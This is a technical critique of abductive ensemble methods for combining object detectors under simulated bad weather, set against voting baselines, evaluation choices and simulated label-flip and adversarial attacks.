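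Both votes on the original predictions mislabel the van, because two detectors make the same mistake. Abduction gets the van right, but only because the error rules have already removed both construction labels. A plurality vote on the unflagged predictions also gets it right. To measure what abduction adds, an experiment would therefore have to compare it with a vote that uses the same error rules, and neither paper describes such a baseline.

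Abduction and voting differ more clearly when several unflagged predictions agree. Suppose five detectors label an object a vehicle with 0.80 confidence, and a sixth labels it a pedestrian with 0.85. A plurality vote chooses "vehicle". The abduction objective does not favor "vehicle" for having four more predictions, and if both labels remain, the tie-breaker chooses "pedestrian". This ignores strong evidence unless the five detectors tend to make the same mistakes.

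## Results under simulated weather

Leiva and colleagues first tested abduction in the 2025 paper. They ran six DETR detectors, each trained in different weather, on the 15 MDS-A test sets. They then combined the outputs with either the integer program or the heuristic, followed by the tie-breaker. The integer program's F1 was on average 13.6% higher than the best single detector's, and its accuracy was 16.6% higher. Accuracy here is a function of F1, so both figures measure the same gain.

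The 13.6% is the average relative gain across the 15 sets. In absolute terms, mean F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.47. The table shows the F1 scores on three contrasting sets.

| Test set | Weather | Best single detector | Majority vote | Integer program | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDS-A_1 | First of the original mixed sets | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| HUM_1 | Very heavy rain, other effects weak | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
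| AM_1 | All five effects very strong | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.18 |

The gain was largest in very heavy rain and almost disappeared on the first mixed set. With all five effects very strong, the integer program did slightly better than the best detector but still misidentified or missed most objects.

The integer program had the highest F1 on all 15 sets, though the heuristic tied with it on the first. The heuristic was less reliable. It beat the best single detector on eight sets, tied with it on three and did worse on four.

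The weather settings only roughly predict how difficult a set is. The paper lists the same settings for MM_2 and MM_3, yet the best detector scored 0.32 on one and 0.41 on the other. This 0.09 difference is larger than the integer program's gain on either set (0.04 and 0.05).

Removing the tie-breaker made no difference to the integer program but lowered the heuristic's F1. On the first mixed set, it fell from 0.58 to 0.52, below the best detector's 0.57. On UM_1, it fell from 0.61 to 0.53, again just below the best detector. At least on these sets, the heuristic's advantage over the best detector came from choosing the most confident label at the end.

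It is less clear how well the tie-breaker works without abduction. A column headed "TB" in the paper's appendix, with an average F1 of 0.37, may show results for the tie-breaker alone. But its scores are almost the same as those of the heuristic without the tie-breaker (0.51 and 0.52 on the first mixed set, and 0.27 for both on the second), so it could be a second version of that test.

### The choice of ε and δ

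The team tried 11 values of the inconsistency budget δ, from 0.01 to 1, and also varied the recall limit ε. They refer to "chosen optimal δ values", typically between 0.1 and 0.3, and cite a sensitivity analysis that measures performance on the test sets. They therefore appear to have used the test labels, which would be unavailable in a novel environment, to help choose the settings.

Picking the best single detector also requires test labels, but there are only six detectors to choose from. The integer program has 121 combinations of ε and δ, with 11 values for each, so it has more chances to get a high score by luck. The majority vote has no such settings.

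In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) compared seven methods for adapting a classifier during use and showed that their ranking can depend on how the settings are chosen. When they chose settings using test labels, EATA came second and TENT came sixth. They also tried five substitutes that need no labels, and EATA did worse than TENT with four of them.

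On one set of corrupted images, TENT classified 60.2% correctly with the best settings. With the settings that made its predictions most confident, its accuracy was 5.3%, compared with 53.6% for the unadapted model. Settings chosen using labels for 100 test images gave 59.2%.

Abduction does not change the detectors, so a poor setting may do less damage. But the average gain of 0.05 is small enough that choosing the settings on the test sets could account for part of it. If δ is a raw count of conflicts, as one reading of the integer program suggests, all values of δ below 1 give the same result, and only ε matters.

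Cross-fitting would give a fairer estimate. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026), which studies a different selection problem, divides its images into five parts and chooses the settings for each part using only the other four. With MDS-A, a team could choose ε and δ on 14 test sets, score the method on the remaining one and repeat this for each set. This would also be closer to real use, since developers may have labelled images of some kinds of bad weather but not of the kind their models will encounter.

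### A second experiment with new detectors

In August 2026, Leiva and colleagues reported results for the six newer detectors, which are based on vision transformers (ViTs), and compared abduction with several forms of voting. The table gives the average F1 over the same 15 test sets.

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Plurality vote | 0.636 |
| Heuristic with tie-breaker | 0.64 |
| Integer program with tie-breaker | 0.632 |
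| Plurality vote without a confidence tie-break | 0.63 |
| Best single detector | 0.55 |
| Average of the six detectors | 0.48 |
| Quorum vote | 0.46 |
| Strict vote | 0.46 |

The integer program improved on the best single detector by about 15%, similar to the gain in the 2025 paper. But a plurality vote, which needs no error rules or optimisation, did just as well. Rounded to two decimals, their F1 scores were the same on nine sets. The vote scored higher on five and the program on one, never by more than 0.01.

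The 2026 paper's supplement nevertheless describes the results on MDS-A as "strong clean-data wins". This is true compared with single detectors and the quorum vote, but not compared with the plurality vote.

It makes sense that the two methods score almost the same. A plurality vote labels every object that any detector finds, and the integer program must label every object that still has an unflagged prediction. The methods can therefore differ mainly on objects with contradictory labels. Neither can correct errors on objects that every detector missed or mislabelled in the same way, and these may be most of the remaining errors.

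Both papers also lack an obvious baseline, a single detector trained on all six kinds of weather. *Domain-Specialized Object Detection via Model-Level Mixtures of Experts* (Pavlitska, Stüven and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on real driving images, using one detector trained on daytime images, another on nighttime images and a third on both.

The detector trained on both usually did better than a fixed combination of the two specialists. With YOLOv7, for example, it had a mean average precision of 59.3% at dawn and dusk, compared with 58.3% for the fixed combination, even though no training images were labelled as dawn or dusk. A network that learned how much weight to give each specialist reached 58.4%.

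The MDS-A experiments do not compare the six combined specialists with a single detector trained on all 6,000 training images, so it is not clear that combining specialists is the best use of those images. The comparison was possible because all the images were available. A team that receives finished detectors without their training data could not train a pooled detector.

### Why the majority vote scored so low in the 2025 paper

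In the 2025 paper, the majority vote had an F1 of 0.05 to 0.39, with an average of 0.20, less than half the average of the best single detector. In the 2026 paper, the plurality vote scored well above the best detector. The two votes most likely differed because the earlier one counted a missing detection as a vote against the object.

Suppose two of six detectors label an object a vehicle and the other four miss it. A plurality vote labels it a vehicle, but a quorum vote, which here needs four detectors, discards it, as does a strict vote.

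The table shows how much recall this can cost. It assumes that the six detectors find objects independently and always label them correctly.

| Share of objects each detector finds | Found by at least one of six | Found by at least four of six |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 82% | 4% |
| 50% | 98% | 34% |
| 70% | over 99% | 74% |

Under these assumptions, a quorum vote finds more objects than a single detector only if each detector finds more than about 65% of them. On the second mixed set, five of the DETR detectors studied by Ngu and colleagues had a recall of only about 0.25. Real detectors tend to find the same easy objects, so in practice the two kinds of vote differ less, but in the same direction.

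The strict box matching in the 2025 paper would have made this worse, because a detector could find an object and still count as missing it. If no other detector's box matched closely enough, the object had a box from only one detector, and a vote requiring several to agree would discard it.

The 2026 paper's scores fit this explanation. Its quorum vote, which used looser matching, scored only slightly below the average single detector (0.46 against 0.48). In the 2025 paper, the majority vote scored much further below the average detector (0.20 against 0.35).

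The 2025 paper's calculation of the vote's scores also has a problem. Accuracy should equal F1/(2 − F1), and the other methods' scores follow this relation apart from rounding. On the first mixed set, the vote's F1 of 0.28 implies an accuracy of 0.16, but the table gives 0.34. Accuracy can never exceed F1 if both are calculated from the same counts. The team may, for example, have averaged F1 over the classes but calculated accuracy over all objects together.

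On the second mixed set, the vote and the integer program have the same accuracy, 0.22, but F1 scores of 0.26 and 0.37. If the accuracy figures are right, the vote's average F1 should be about 0.30 instead of 0.20. That is still well below the best single detector's 0.42, so a calculation error alone does not explain the vote's poor result.

A missing detection provides some information, and a system can use it without letting misses outvote the detectors that found the object. *ALFA* (2019), an earlier method for combining detectors, assigns artificial scores to each detector that missed an object. Most of the score goes to "no object", and the rest is divided equally among the classes. A miss therefore lowers confidence in the object without favouring any class. An adjustable setting determines how much a miss counts.

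The 2025 paper thus supports the claim that abduction can beat single detectors, but not that it beats voting in general. Running a plurality vote on the original DETR outputs would directly test how the two methods compare. On the newer detectors, abduction does no better than a plurality vote under ordinary conditions, so the case for it depends on how well it resists coordinated false labels.

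### Oracle ceilings

Voting and abduction both select from labels that the detectors have already produced, so neither can label an object correctly if no detector did. In the 2026 paper, Leiva and colleagues therefore calculated how well a perfect selector, or oracle, would do.

The two limits used are detection coverage and oracle recall. Detection coverage is the share of real objects that at least one detector finds, regardless of the label. Oracle recall is the share that at least one detector both finds and labels correctly. The difference between them is the share of objects that some detector finds but none labels correctly.

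Suppose 60% of the objects get the right label from at least one detector. A perfect selector would keep those labels and reject everything else, so its recall would be 0.60 and its precision 1. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.60/1.60 = 0.75, and no method that only selects from the detectors' labels could score higher.

A ceiling makes it easier to judge the size of a gain. If the best detector had an F1 of 0.55, abduction reached 0.63 and the ceiling was 0.75, abduction would achieve 40% of the possible gain (0.08 of 0.20). *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* uses an oracle as its ceiling and finds that one selection score achieves only 4.5% of the available gain.

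Leiva and colleagues plot the ceilings for five of the test sets. They report that the plurality vote and both forms of abduction come close to the ceilings, while the quorum and strict votes stay far below. In their table, the plurality vote has the same F1 as the integer program on four of these sets and a higher one on the fifth (0.76 compared with 0.75), although they state that the integer program comes closest to the ceilings.

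Adding detectors can raise the upper limit on a voting system's performance without improving its actual performance. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* calculates upper and lower limits on the performance of any vote, using images from a driving simulator. Going from two detectors to five raised the upper limit from 0.90 to 0.96. But when the system kept everything that any detector found, its mean average precision fell from 0.580 to 0.563, because the extra detectors added mistakes as well as correct detections.

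### Running times

The integer program took 264 to 349 seconds on a test set of 1,000 images, or about 0.3 seconds per image, while the heuristic took at most 0.02 seconds per image. The integer program may be fast enough for searching recorded footage of a disaster area, but it is slow for guiding a drone in flight. Running the detectors takes additional time.

Leiva and colleagues report that the integer program takes 0.21 seconds per object on the smallest set and 0.005 seconds on the largest. The second figure is probably a misprint, because 349 seconds divided by 6,700 objects is about 0.05 seconds. The program is about 18 times slower than the heuristic on the largest sets and about 140 times slower on the smallest, though they describe it as roughly 30 times slower.

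The paper suggests using the integer program if its small gain in F1 is worth the wait. On these test sets, however, the heuristic's average F1 was slightly higher. The program did clearly better with the older DETR detectors, where its average F1 was 0.47 and the heuristic's was 0.43.

### Errors the tests leave out

Both experiments relied on the true boxes to match detections. The main results in the 2026 paper also exclude ghosts, which are detections that match no real object. The error types listed in *TIDE* (2020), a widely used tool for analysing detectors, help to show which errors this leaves out.

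| Error | Meaning | Treatment in the 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | The box fits but the label is wrong | Counts as an error |
| Localization | The label is right but the box fits poorly | Deleted if the IoU is below 0.5 |
| Both | The label is wrong and the box fits poorly | Deleted if the IoU is below 0.5 |
| Duplicate | One detector draws several boxes on an object | Only the best-fitting box remains |
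| Background | The box contains no object | Deleted |
| Missed object | No box matches the object | Lowers recall |

The experiment therefore tests whether a method can choose the right label for an object known to exist, not whether it can recognise a false alarm or choose between badly placed boxes.

False alarms are a major source of error on real drone images. *LAF-YOLOv10 with Partial Convolution Backbone, Attention-Guided Feature Pyramid, Auxiliary P2 Head* (2026) analyses a detector's errors on VisDrone, a standard collection of such images, and identifies two main types of failure. Missed objects reduced the detector's mean average precision by 10.2 points, and background false alarms reduced it by 6.4.

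Error detection rules cannot detect missed objects, because a rule can only flag a prediction. *From internal representations to model improvement through prediction errors* (2026) estimates the probability that each box is wrong. It excludes missed objects from that estimate for the same reason and counts them separately. With either method, a user could see that only doubtful boxes were removed and still not know how many objects the model missed.

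Deleting ghosts can also change which method scores best. Suppose an image contains 10 objects. A plurality vote labels eight correctly, mislabels one and misses one, while a quorum vote labels five correctly and discards the rest. Their F1 scores are 0.84 and 0.67. If each of the six detectors also draws one false box, all in different places, the plurality vote keeps all six. Its F1 falls to 0.64, below that of the quorum vote, which discards the false boxes and stays at 0.67.

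The 2026 paper has one test that counts ghosts, with only two detectors on real aerial images. There, the quorum vote had much higher precision than the plurality vote (0.962 compared with 0.785) but lower recall (0.484 compared with 0.588). Its F1 was only 0.03 lower, whereas on MDS-A the difference was almost 0.18. The ghosts may explain only part of this smaller difference, because the number of detectors also differs.

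Including ghosts (false boxes) might help abduction relative to a plurality vote, since abduction's error rules can flag ghosts that the vote would keep. But in the test with two detectors, both methods had an F1 of 0.672. On MDS-A, the error predictors missed about four out of five errors, so they would probably miss many ghosts there too.

The box matching may also have inflated the main result of the 2025 paper. The procedure starts from the true boxes of the real objects and looks for a detection to assign to each one, so most false detections on empty ground never reach the abduction step. The single detectors seem to have been scored without this filtering, since their average F1 on the first two mixed sets, 0.52 and 0.29, is the same as in the ordinary scores that Ngu and colleagues published. If those scores include the false detections, part of the 13.6% gain comes from matching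 against the true boxes.

### Matching boxes in a deployed system

A deployed system must group the detectors' boxes by their overlap with one another, which is harder than comparing each box with a true one. Suppose the true box is a 10-by-10 square, one detector's box is 2 units too far left and another's is 2 units too far right. Each has an IoU of 0.67 with the true box, so both would match it in the 2026 experiment. But their IoU with each other is only 0.43, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would treat them as two objects.

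If the two detectors gave different labels, the system would then fail to detect the contradiction and would report both a vehicle and a pedestrian. A lower threshold would make this less likely but could merge objects that are close together. For example, a pedestrian standing beside a van might be grouped with the van, and the system would flag their two correct labels as contradictory.

Two labels can contradict each other only if the system assigns them to the same object, so consistency checking needs to group boxes even when their labels differ. Many existing methods for combining boxes are unsuitable because they group only boxes with the same label. *Beyond Boundaries* (2025) points out this problem in weighted boxes fusion, a common method that averages overlapping boxes. The paper's own method groups boxes with a large overlap, regardless of their labels.

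The system would also have to decide what to do with a box that only one detector draws. The box may mark a real object that the others missed, or it may be a false alarm. *DRAFE* (2026), which combines three detectors of road traffic, keeps the highest confidence score in each group of boxes and raises it by 3% if two detectors agree or 6% if all three do. A box from only one detector keeps its original score, so agreement affects the ranking only slightly.

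Results from systems that group boxes without using the true boxes are less encouraging than those on MDS-A. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* grouped boxes by label and overlap and counted false alarms as usual. The best of its original five detectors, RetinaNet, had a mean average precision of 0.588. The study also tested all 35 combinations of three detectors from a pool of seven, each with three voting rules. Only one combination scored higher than RetinaNet alone, at 0.593.

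Those images come from a driving simulator, and the detectors were not specialized for different weather conditions, so the result may not carry over to MDS-A. Still, a fair test of abduction would have to form its groups similarly, without using labels, and count false alarms in the score.

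## Cues from embeddings, and resistance to coordinated false labels

In August 2026, Leiva and colleagues replaced the hand-written cues in their original system with a cue that an algorithm learns from each detector's internal features. They also tested the system against a simulated attacker who makes several detectors give an object the same wrong label.

### Why hand-written cues may not carry over

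Hand-written cues are the same for every detector, and some need information that a new scene may not provide, such as a street map. Other cues can still be computed but no longer indicate errors. After an earthquake, many people stand in parks, so a pedestrian away from the street is not unusual. One cue that Ngu and colleagues supply with MDS-A is based on the assumption that pedestrians and vehicles do not overlap, which is false when rescuers lean into a car.

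### Label vector pools

An embedding is the list of numbers a neural network uses to represent an input internally. Inputs that the network treats as similar have embeddings that are close together, so the distance between embeddings can serve as a cue that requires no knowledge of streets or sizes.

The idea comes from work on classification. CLIP normally classifies an image by comparing its embedding with the embeddings of the class names, which works poorly for names with little meaning, such as "ZIL103". In *LVP-CLIP*, Ma, Ren and colleagues (2024) instead compared the image's embedding with those of labelled training images, stored in a "label vector pool" for each class. On a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes, using the class names gave 73.3% accuracy. Storing the embeddings of all 500 training images per class raised it to 78.2%, and storing only each class's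 average embedding raised it to 80.1%.

Leiva and colleagues use the pools to detect errors. They prepare each detector separately:

1. They run the detector on its own training images and collect the embedding of every detection, a list of 1,024 numbers.
2. For each class, they sort the embeddings into three clusters with k-means, an algorithm that groups nearby points. The center of each cluster is a prototype. With four classes, each detector has 12 prototypes.
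3. They calculate the distance from each training detection to all 12 prototypes and check whether the detection was right. It counts as an error unless it matches a real object of the same class with an IoU of at least 0.5.
4. For each class, they train a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. From the 12 distances, it estimates the probability that a detection is wrong.
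5. The rule learner chooses how high this probability must be to trigger a flag.

Each class has three prototypes because its members can look quite different, as vehicles do from different angles. The detectors cannot share prototypes because each detector has learned its own embeddings.

In the last step, the candidate cues are thresholds, such as an error probability of at least 0.6 or at least 0.8. Any detection that meets the 0.8 threshold also meets the 0.6 threshold, so joining the two cues with "or" is the same as using 0.6 alone. The learner therefore chooses one threshold for each detector and class. A higher recall limit ε leads to a lower threshold and more flags.

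Suppose the fog detector labels a snow-covered van "construction". The table gives invented distances from the van's embedding to the detector's prototypes.

| Class | Prototype 1 | Prototype 2 | Prototype 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 9 | 14 | 16 |
| Construction | 11 | 15 | 18 |
| Nature | 19 | 20 | 23 |
| Pedestrian | 21 | 24 | 25 |

Most of the detector's correct "construction" labels in training were within 7 units of a construction prototype. The van is 11 units away and slightly closer to a vehicle prototype. If about 70% of the training detections with similar distances were wrong, the forest returns an error probability of about 0.70. With a threshold of 0.6, the rule flags the label, which excludes it from abduction. With a smaller ε, the threshold might be 0.8, and the label would remain available for abduction.

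To use the learned cue, a team needs the detector's embeddings and its labelled training images. A team that receives only boxes and labels from a commercial service can't use this cue, but it could still use one based on box size.

### How many errors the learned cue finds

The error predictors had an average precision of 0.74 and recall of 0.19, so they would flag about 19 of every 100 wrong predictions, along with about 7 correct ones. Recall was low for every detector, from 0.13 for the snow detector to 0.25 for the maple-leaf detector and the detector trained without weather.

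One likely reason is that the detector calculates its label from the same embedding. If it mistakes a van for a building, the van's embedding probably lies near the construction prototypes, so the distances look normal. The cue works best on borderline cases like the one in the example.

The forests may also perform poorly in unfamiliar weather. A decision tree cannot extrapolate, so it treats a detection far outside the range of the training data like the most extreme detections in that data.

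### Two different filters with the same F1

Leiva and colleagues ran abduction with each kind of cue on five test sets. Switching cues never changed the F1 score by more than 0.0018. On the first mixed set, for example, the integer program scored 0.7534 with the hand-written cues and 0.7538 with the learned one. They conclude that the learned cue makes the method portable without measurably reducing performance.

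But the two filters flagged almost entirely different detections. On the first mixed set, with ε at 0.5, the hand-written cues alone flagged 4,921 detections, the learned cue alone flagged 3,347, and both flagged 405, which is only 4.7% of all flagged detections.

Even that overlap is about what chance would produce. The largest test set has roughly 6,700 detected objects, so six detectors can have made at most about 40,000 detections. Two filters that each flagged as many detections as these did, but picked them at random from 40,000, would have about 500 in common. If both filters mainly caught errors, they should overlap more than that, unless they catch different errors.

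Leiva and colleagues favor this last explanation. In their examples, the learned cue catches oddities in one detector's embeddings, while the hand-written cues catch mistakes of geometry and context. It is also possible that at least one filter flags many correct predictions, which an ε of 0.5 would allow.

Equal F1 therefore does not show that the filters detect errors equally well. The scores are probably equal because filtering hardly affects the final result on clean data. If four detectors correctly label a van and a filter wrongly deletes two of the labels, the other two still identify it as a vehicle. A plurality vote, which uses no error rules, does as well as abduction on these images. The scores also appear to be each filter's best over a range of settings, which would hide differences between the filters.

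The team also tried combining the filters. On one of the hardest sets, AM_1, the integer program had these F1 scores:

| Predictions deleted | F1 |
|---|---|
| Those flagged by the hand-written cues | 0.344 |
| Those flagged by the learned cue | 0.342 |
| Those flagged by either | 0.330 |
| Those flagged by both | 0.329 |

Leiva and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the combined filter being too strict. That could be true of deleting everything that either filter flags, but it can't explain the last row, because deleting only what both filters flag is more lenient than using either filter alone.

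If the filters overlap as little on AM_1 as on the first mixed set, the last row is nearly equivalent to using no filter. Filtering would then add only about 0.01 on this set, and a match to within 0.002 would be weak evidence of the learned cue's quality. Running the integer program without any error rules would show whether this is true, but the team does not report that test.

### The coordinated label-flip attack

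The simulated attacker can change the detectors' outputs but cannot retrain them. For each object, with a probability called the flip rate, the simulation picks three of the six detectors and makes them all give the object the same wrong class.

Leiva and colleagues call the three compromised detectors a minority, but they are half of the six and can be a majority of those that found the object. If four detectors find a van and the attack changes three of their labels, a plurality vote mislabels the van.

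The table shows the average F1 over the 15 test sets. The vote and both forms of abduction use confidence scores to break ties.

| Flip rate | Best single detector | Plurality vote | Integer program | Heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
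| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Abduction takes the lead at a flip rate of 0.3. At 0.4, the integer program beats the plurality vote on 14 of the 15 sets and ties on the other. At 0.9, its average is 22% higher than the vote's. It has lost a third of its F1 by this point, although Leiva and colleagues write that it has "barely moved."

Abduction has an advantage over the plurality vote only when the attack is widespread. At a flip rate of 0.2, where the attacker targets one object in five, the two methods have the same average.

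Stricter voting does not protect against the attack. At a flip rate of 0.9, the quorum vote scores 0.25 and the strict vote scores 0.24. A plurality vote without the confidence tie-break also falls to 0.25, because the attack produces many three-to-three ties.

### Why abduction resists

Leiva and colleagues attribute the result to accepting predictions based on their consistency instead of counting votes. But consistency alone cannot show which of two conflicting labels is false, because keeping either one improves the integer program's objective equally.

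Rejecting all of a detector's predictions of one class should not help much either. The simulation spreads the false labels at random over detectors and classes, so no detector is especially unreliable on any one class.

The error rules are a better explanation. The simulation replaces the label but apparently leaves the embedding unchanged, so if the attack relabels a van as a pedestrian, the van's embedding still lies among the vehicle prototypes. The forest that checks "pedestrian" labels then receives a short distance to the vehicle prototypes and a long distance to the pedestrian prototypes. Natural errors rarely cause such a clear mismatch, because the detector calculates the label from the embedding, but this attack can cause one with every false label.

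The gap between the integer program and the heuristic fits this explanation. The heuristic tends to choose the lowest ε that the inconsistency budget allows, so it probably applies the error rules less strictly and keeps more false labels.

If the embeddings are intact, a much simpler defense would be to run each detector's last layer again on the stored embedding, which would recover the original label every time. The experiment therefore represents an attacker who can alter labels after the detector has produced them but cannot alter the embeddings, for instance by tampering with a data link that carries only the labels. Digital signatures on the detectors' outputs would also expose such tampering.

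### Two detectors on real images

The team's only test on real images uses DroneVehicle, a collection of 28,439 pairs of aerial images that show the same scene in color and infrared. The team trained one detector on 2,000 color images and another on the matching infrared images, then ran both on 250 color and 250 infrared images from different places. Half the test images were therefore of a type that each detector was not trained on. The collection has five vehicle classes, but neither detector learned to recognise vans or freight cars, which left cars, trucks and buses.

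The table gives the results without an attack, counting false boxes as errors.

| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Color detector | 0.841 | 0.514 | 0.638 |
| Infrared detector | 0.871 | 0.558 | 0.680 |
| Plurality vote | 0.785 | 0.588 | 0.672 |
| Quorum vote | 0.962 | 0.484 | 0.644 |
| Integer program | 0.792 | 0.584 | 0.672 |
| Heuristic | 0.792 | 0.584 | 0.672 |

Abduction had almost nothing to resolve, because the inconsistency between the two detectors was only 0.0002. Its F1 score matched the plurality vote's and was slightly below that of the infrared detector alone. Together, the two detectors found a few more objects but also added the false boxes from both. The error rules removed few of these, since precision was only 0.007 higher than with the plurality vote.

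The team then simulated an attack that changes the label from one of the two detectors. Both forms of abduction outperformed every other method at flip rates of 0.1 and above. At 0.9, the heuristic had an F1 of 0.410 and the integer program 0.395, compared with 0.376 for the plurality vote and 0.367 for the best single detector. When the two detectors disagree, neither label has a majority, so the plurality vote depends on the confidence scores. Abduction's lead therefore probably comes from the error rules.

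That lead is small compared with what was possible. Both detectors find and correctly label about 48% of the objects, and the attack changes only one of the two labels. A perfect filter would delete the false label and keep the correct one, which would give an F1 of about 0.64 at a flip rate of 0.9, based on the scores without an attack. The integer program achieved about 7% of the possible gain over the plurality vote, and the heuristic about 13%.

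Leiva and colleagues state that the filter flags the changed labels, but these figures suggest that it missed most of them or deleted many correct labels too. The forests were trained on natural errors, which would rarely include a typical car labelled "bus", so they may miss even an obvious mismatch.

### Attacks on the image itself

An attacker can also alter the image before the detectors process it. An adversarial example is an input with changes, often barely visible to people, calculated to make a model err. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* that one altered image can push models towards the same chosen wrong label, even models the attacker did not use to prepare it, and that this works more often when the attacker prepares the image with more models.

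Such an attack changes the embedding as well as the label. If it moves a van's embedding close to the pedestrian prototypes, the learned cue will not flag a "pedestrian" label. If the embedding ends up far from all the prototypes, the cue may still flag the label. The label-flip experiment cannot show which outcome is more likely.

Attacks can also hide objects. In *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space*, Zhu, Ming and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this against detectors that combine visible and infrared images, including on the DroneVehicle dataset. If an object is hidden from every detector, there is no label to check.

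*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, 2026) tests a consistency check on altered images of road scenes. It compares an object detector with a segmentation model, which outlines each object. For each model, it calculates the share of detections that match one from the other model in place and label. The consistency score is the harmonic mean of these two shares. The table shows the results for one pair of models, with mean average precision in percent.

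| Attack | Detector's precision | Segmentation model's precision | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| On the detector | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| On the segmentation model | 18.2 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| On both | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| On both, also seeking agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The attack was easy to notice even when it fooled both models, because they made different mistakes. When the attacker also tried to make the outputs agree, the consistency score still separated altered images from clean ones with an area under the curve of 0.95.

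This is encouraging for detecting an attack but not for correcting its effects. When the attacker targeted both models, neither produced many correct labels, so abduction would have had few correct labels to choose from. The score also covers a whole image. If an attacker relabelled one object out of 20 and both models agreed on the false label, the score would not fall.

A group of detectors withstands attack better when its members share fewer weaknesses. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measures this by counting the distinct altered inputs an attacker needs to fool a given share of the models, then dividing by the number of models. For a group of six detectors, the value is 2/6, or 0.33, if two altered images are enough to fool them all, and 1 if each detector needs its own.

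They compared groups of models that recognise handwritten digits and found that the most robust group combined different architectures and training methods. Groups with a single architecture were easier to fool, even when the training varied. In another test, they trained 20 varied models further on labels from a shared "teacher" model. Fewer altered images were then enough to fool most of the group, although each model alone was about as easy to fool as before. The six newer MDS-A detectors resemble the single-architecture groups, so they may also share many weaknesses.

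*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) also links similarity to shared weakness, proving for linear models that attacks transfer better between more similar models. Similar models can still be useful for detecting an attack. In tests by Chen and colleagues, pairs with similar architectures were the best at revealing an attack, because it disrupted the two models in visibly different ways. A team that wants correct labels during an attack has more reason to choose dissimilar detectors.

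Detectors made more robust in the same way may still be vulnerable to the same attacks. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that defenses with similar training goals can keep the same weaknesses, so an attack on one also works on others. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that language models using several image encoders at once were only as robust as the weakest encoder. That result may not apply to separate detectors, because a system can reject their outputs individually.

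Training models to differ from one another helps prevent an attack on one from fooling the others. *CEAR* (2026) describes a group of image classifiers trained this way. Attacks prepared against one member succeeded 46% of the time across the group, compared with 60% and 97% for two earlier defenses.
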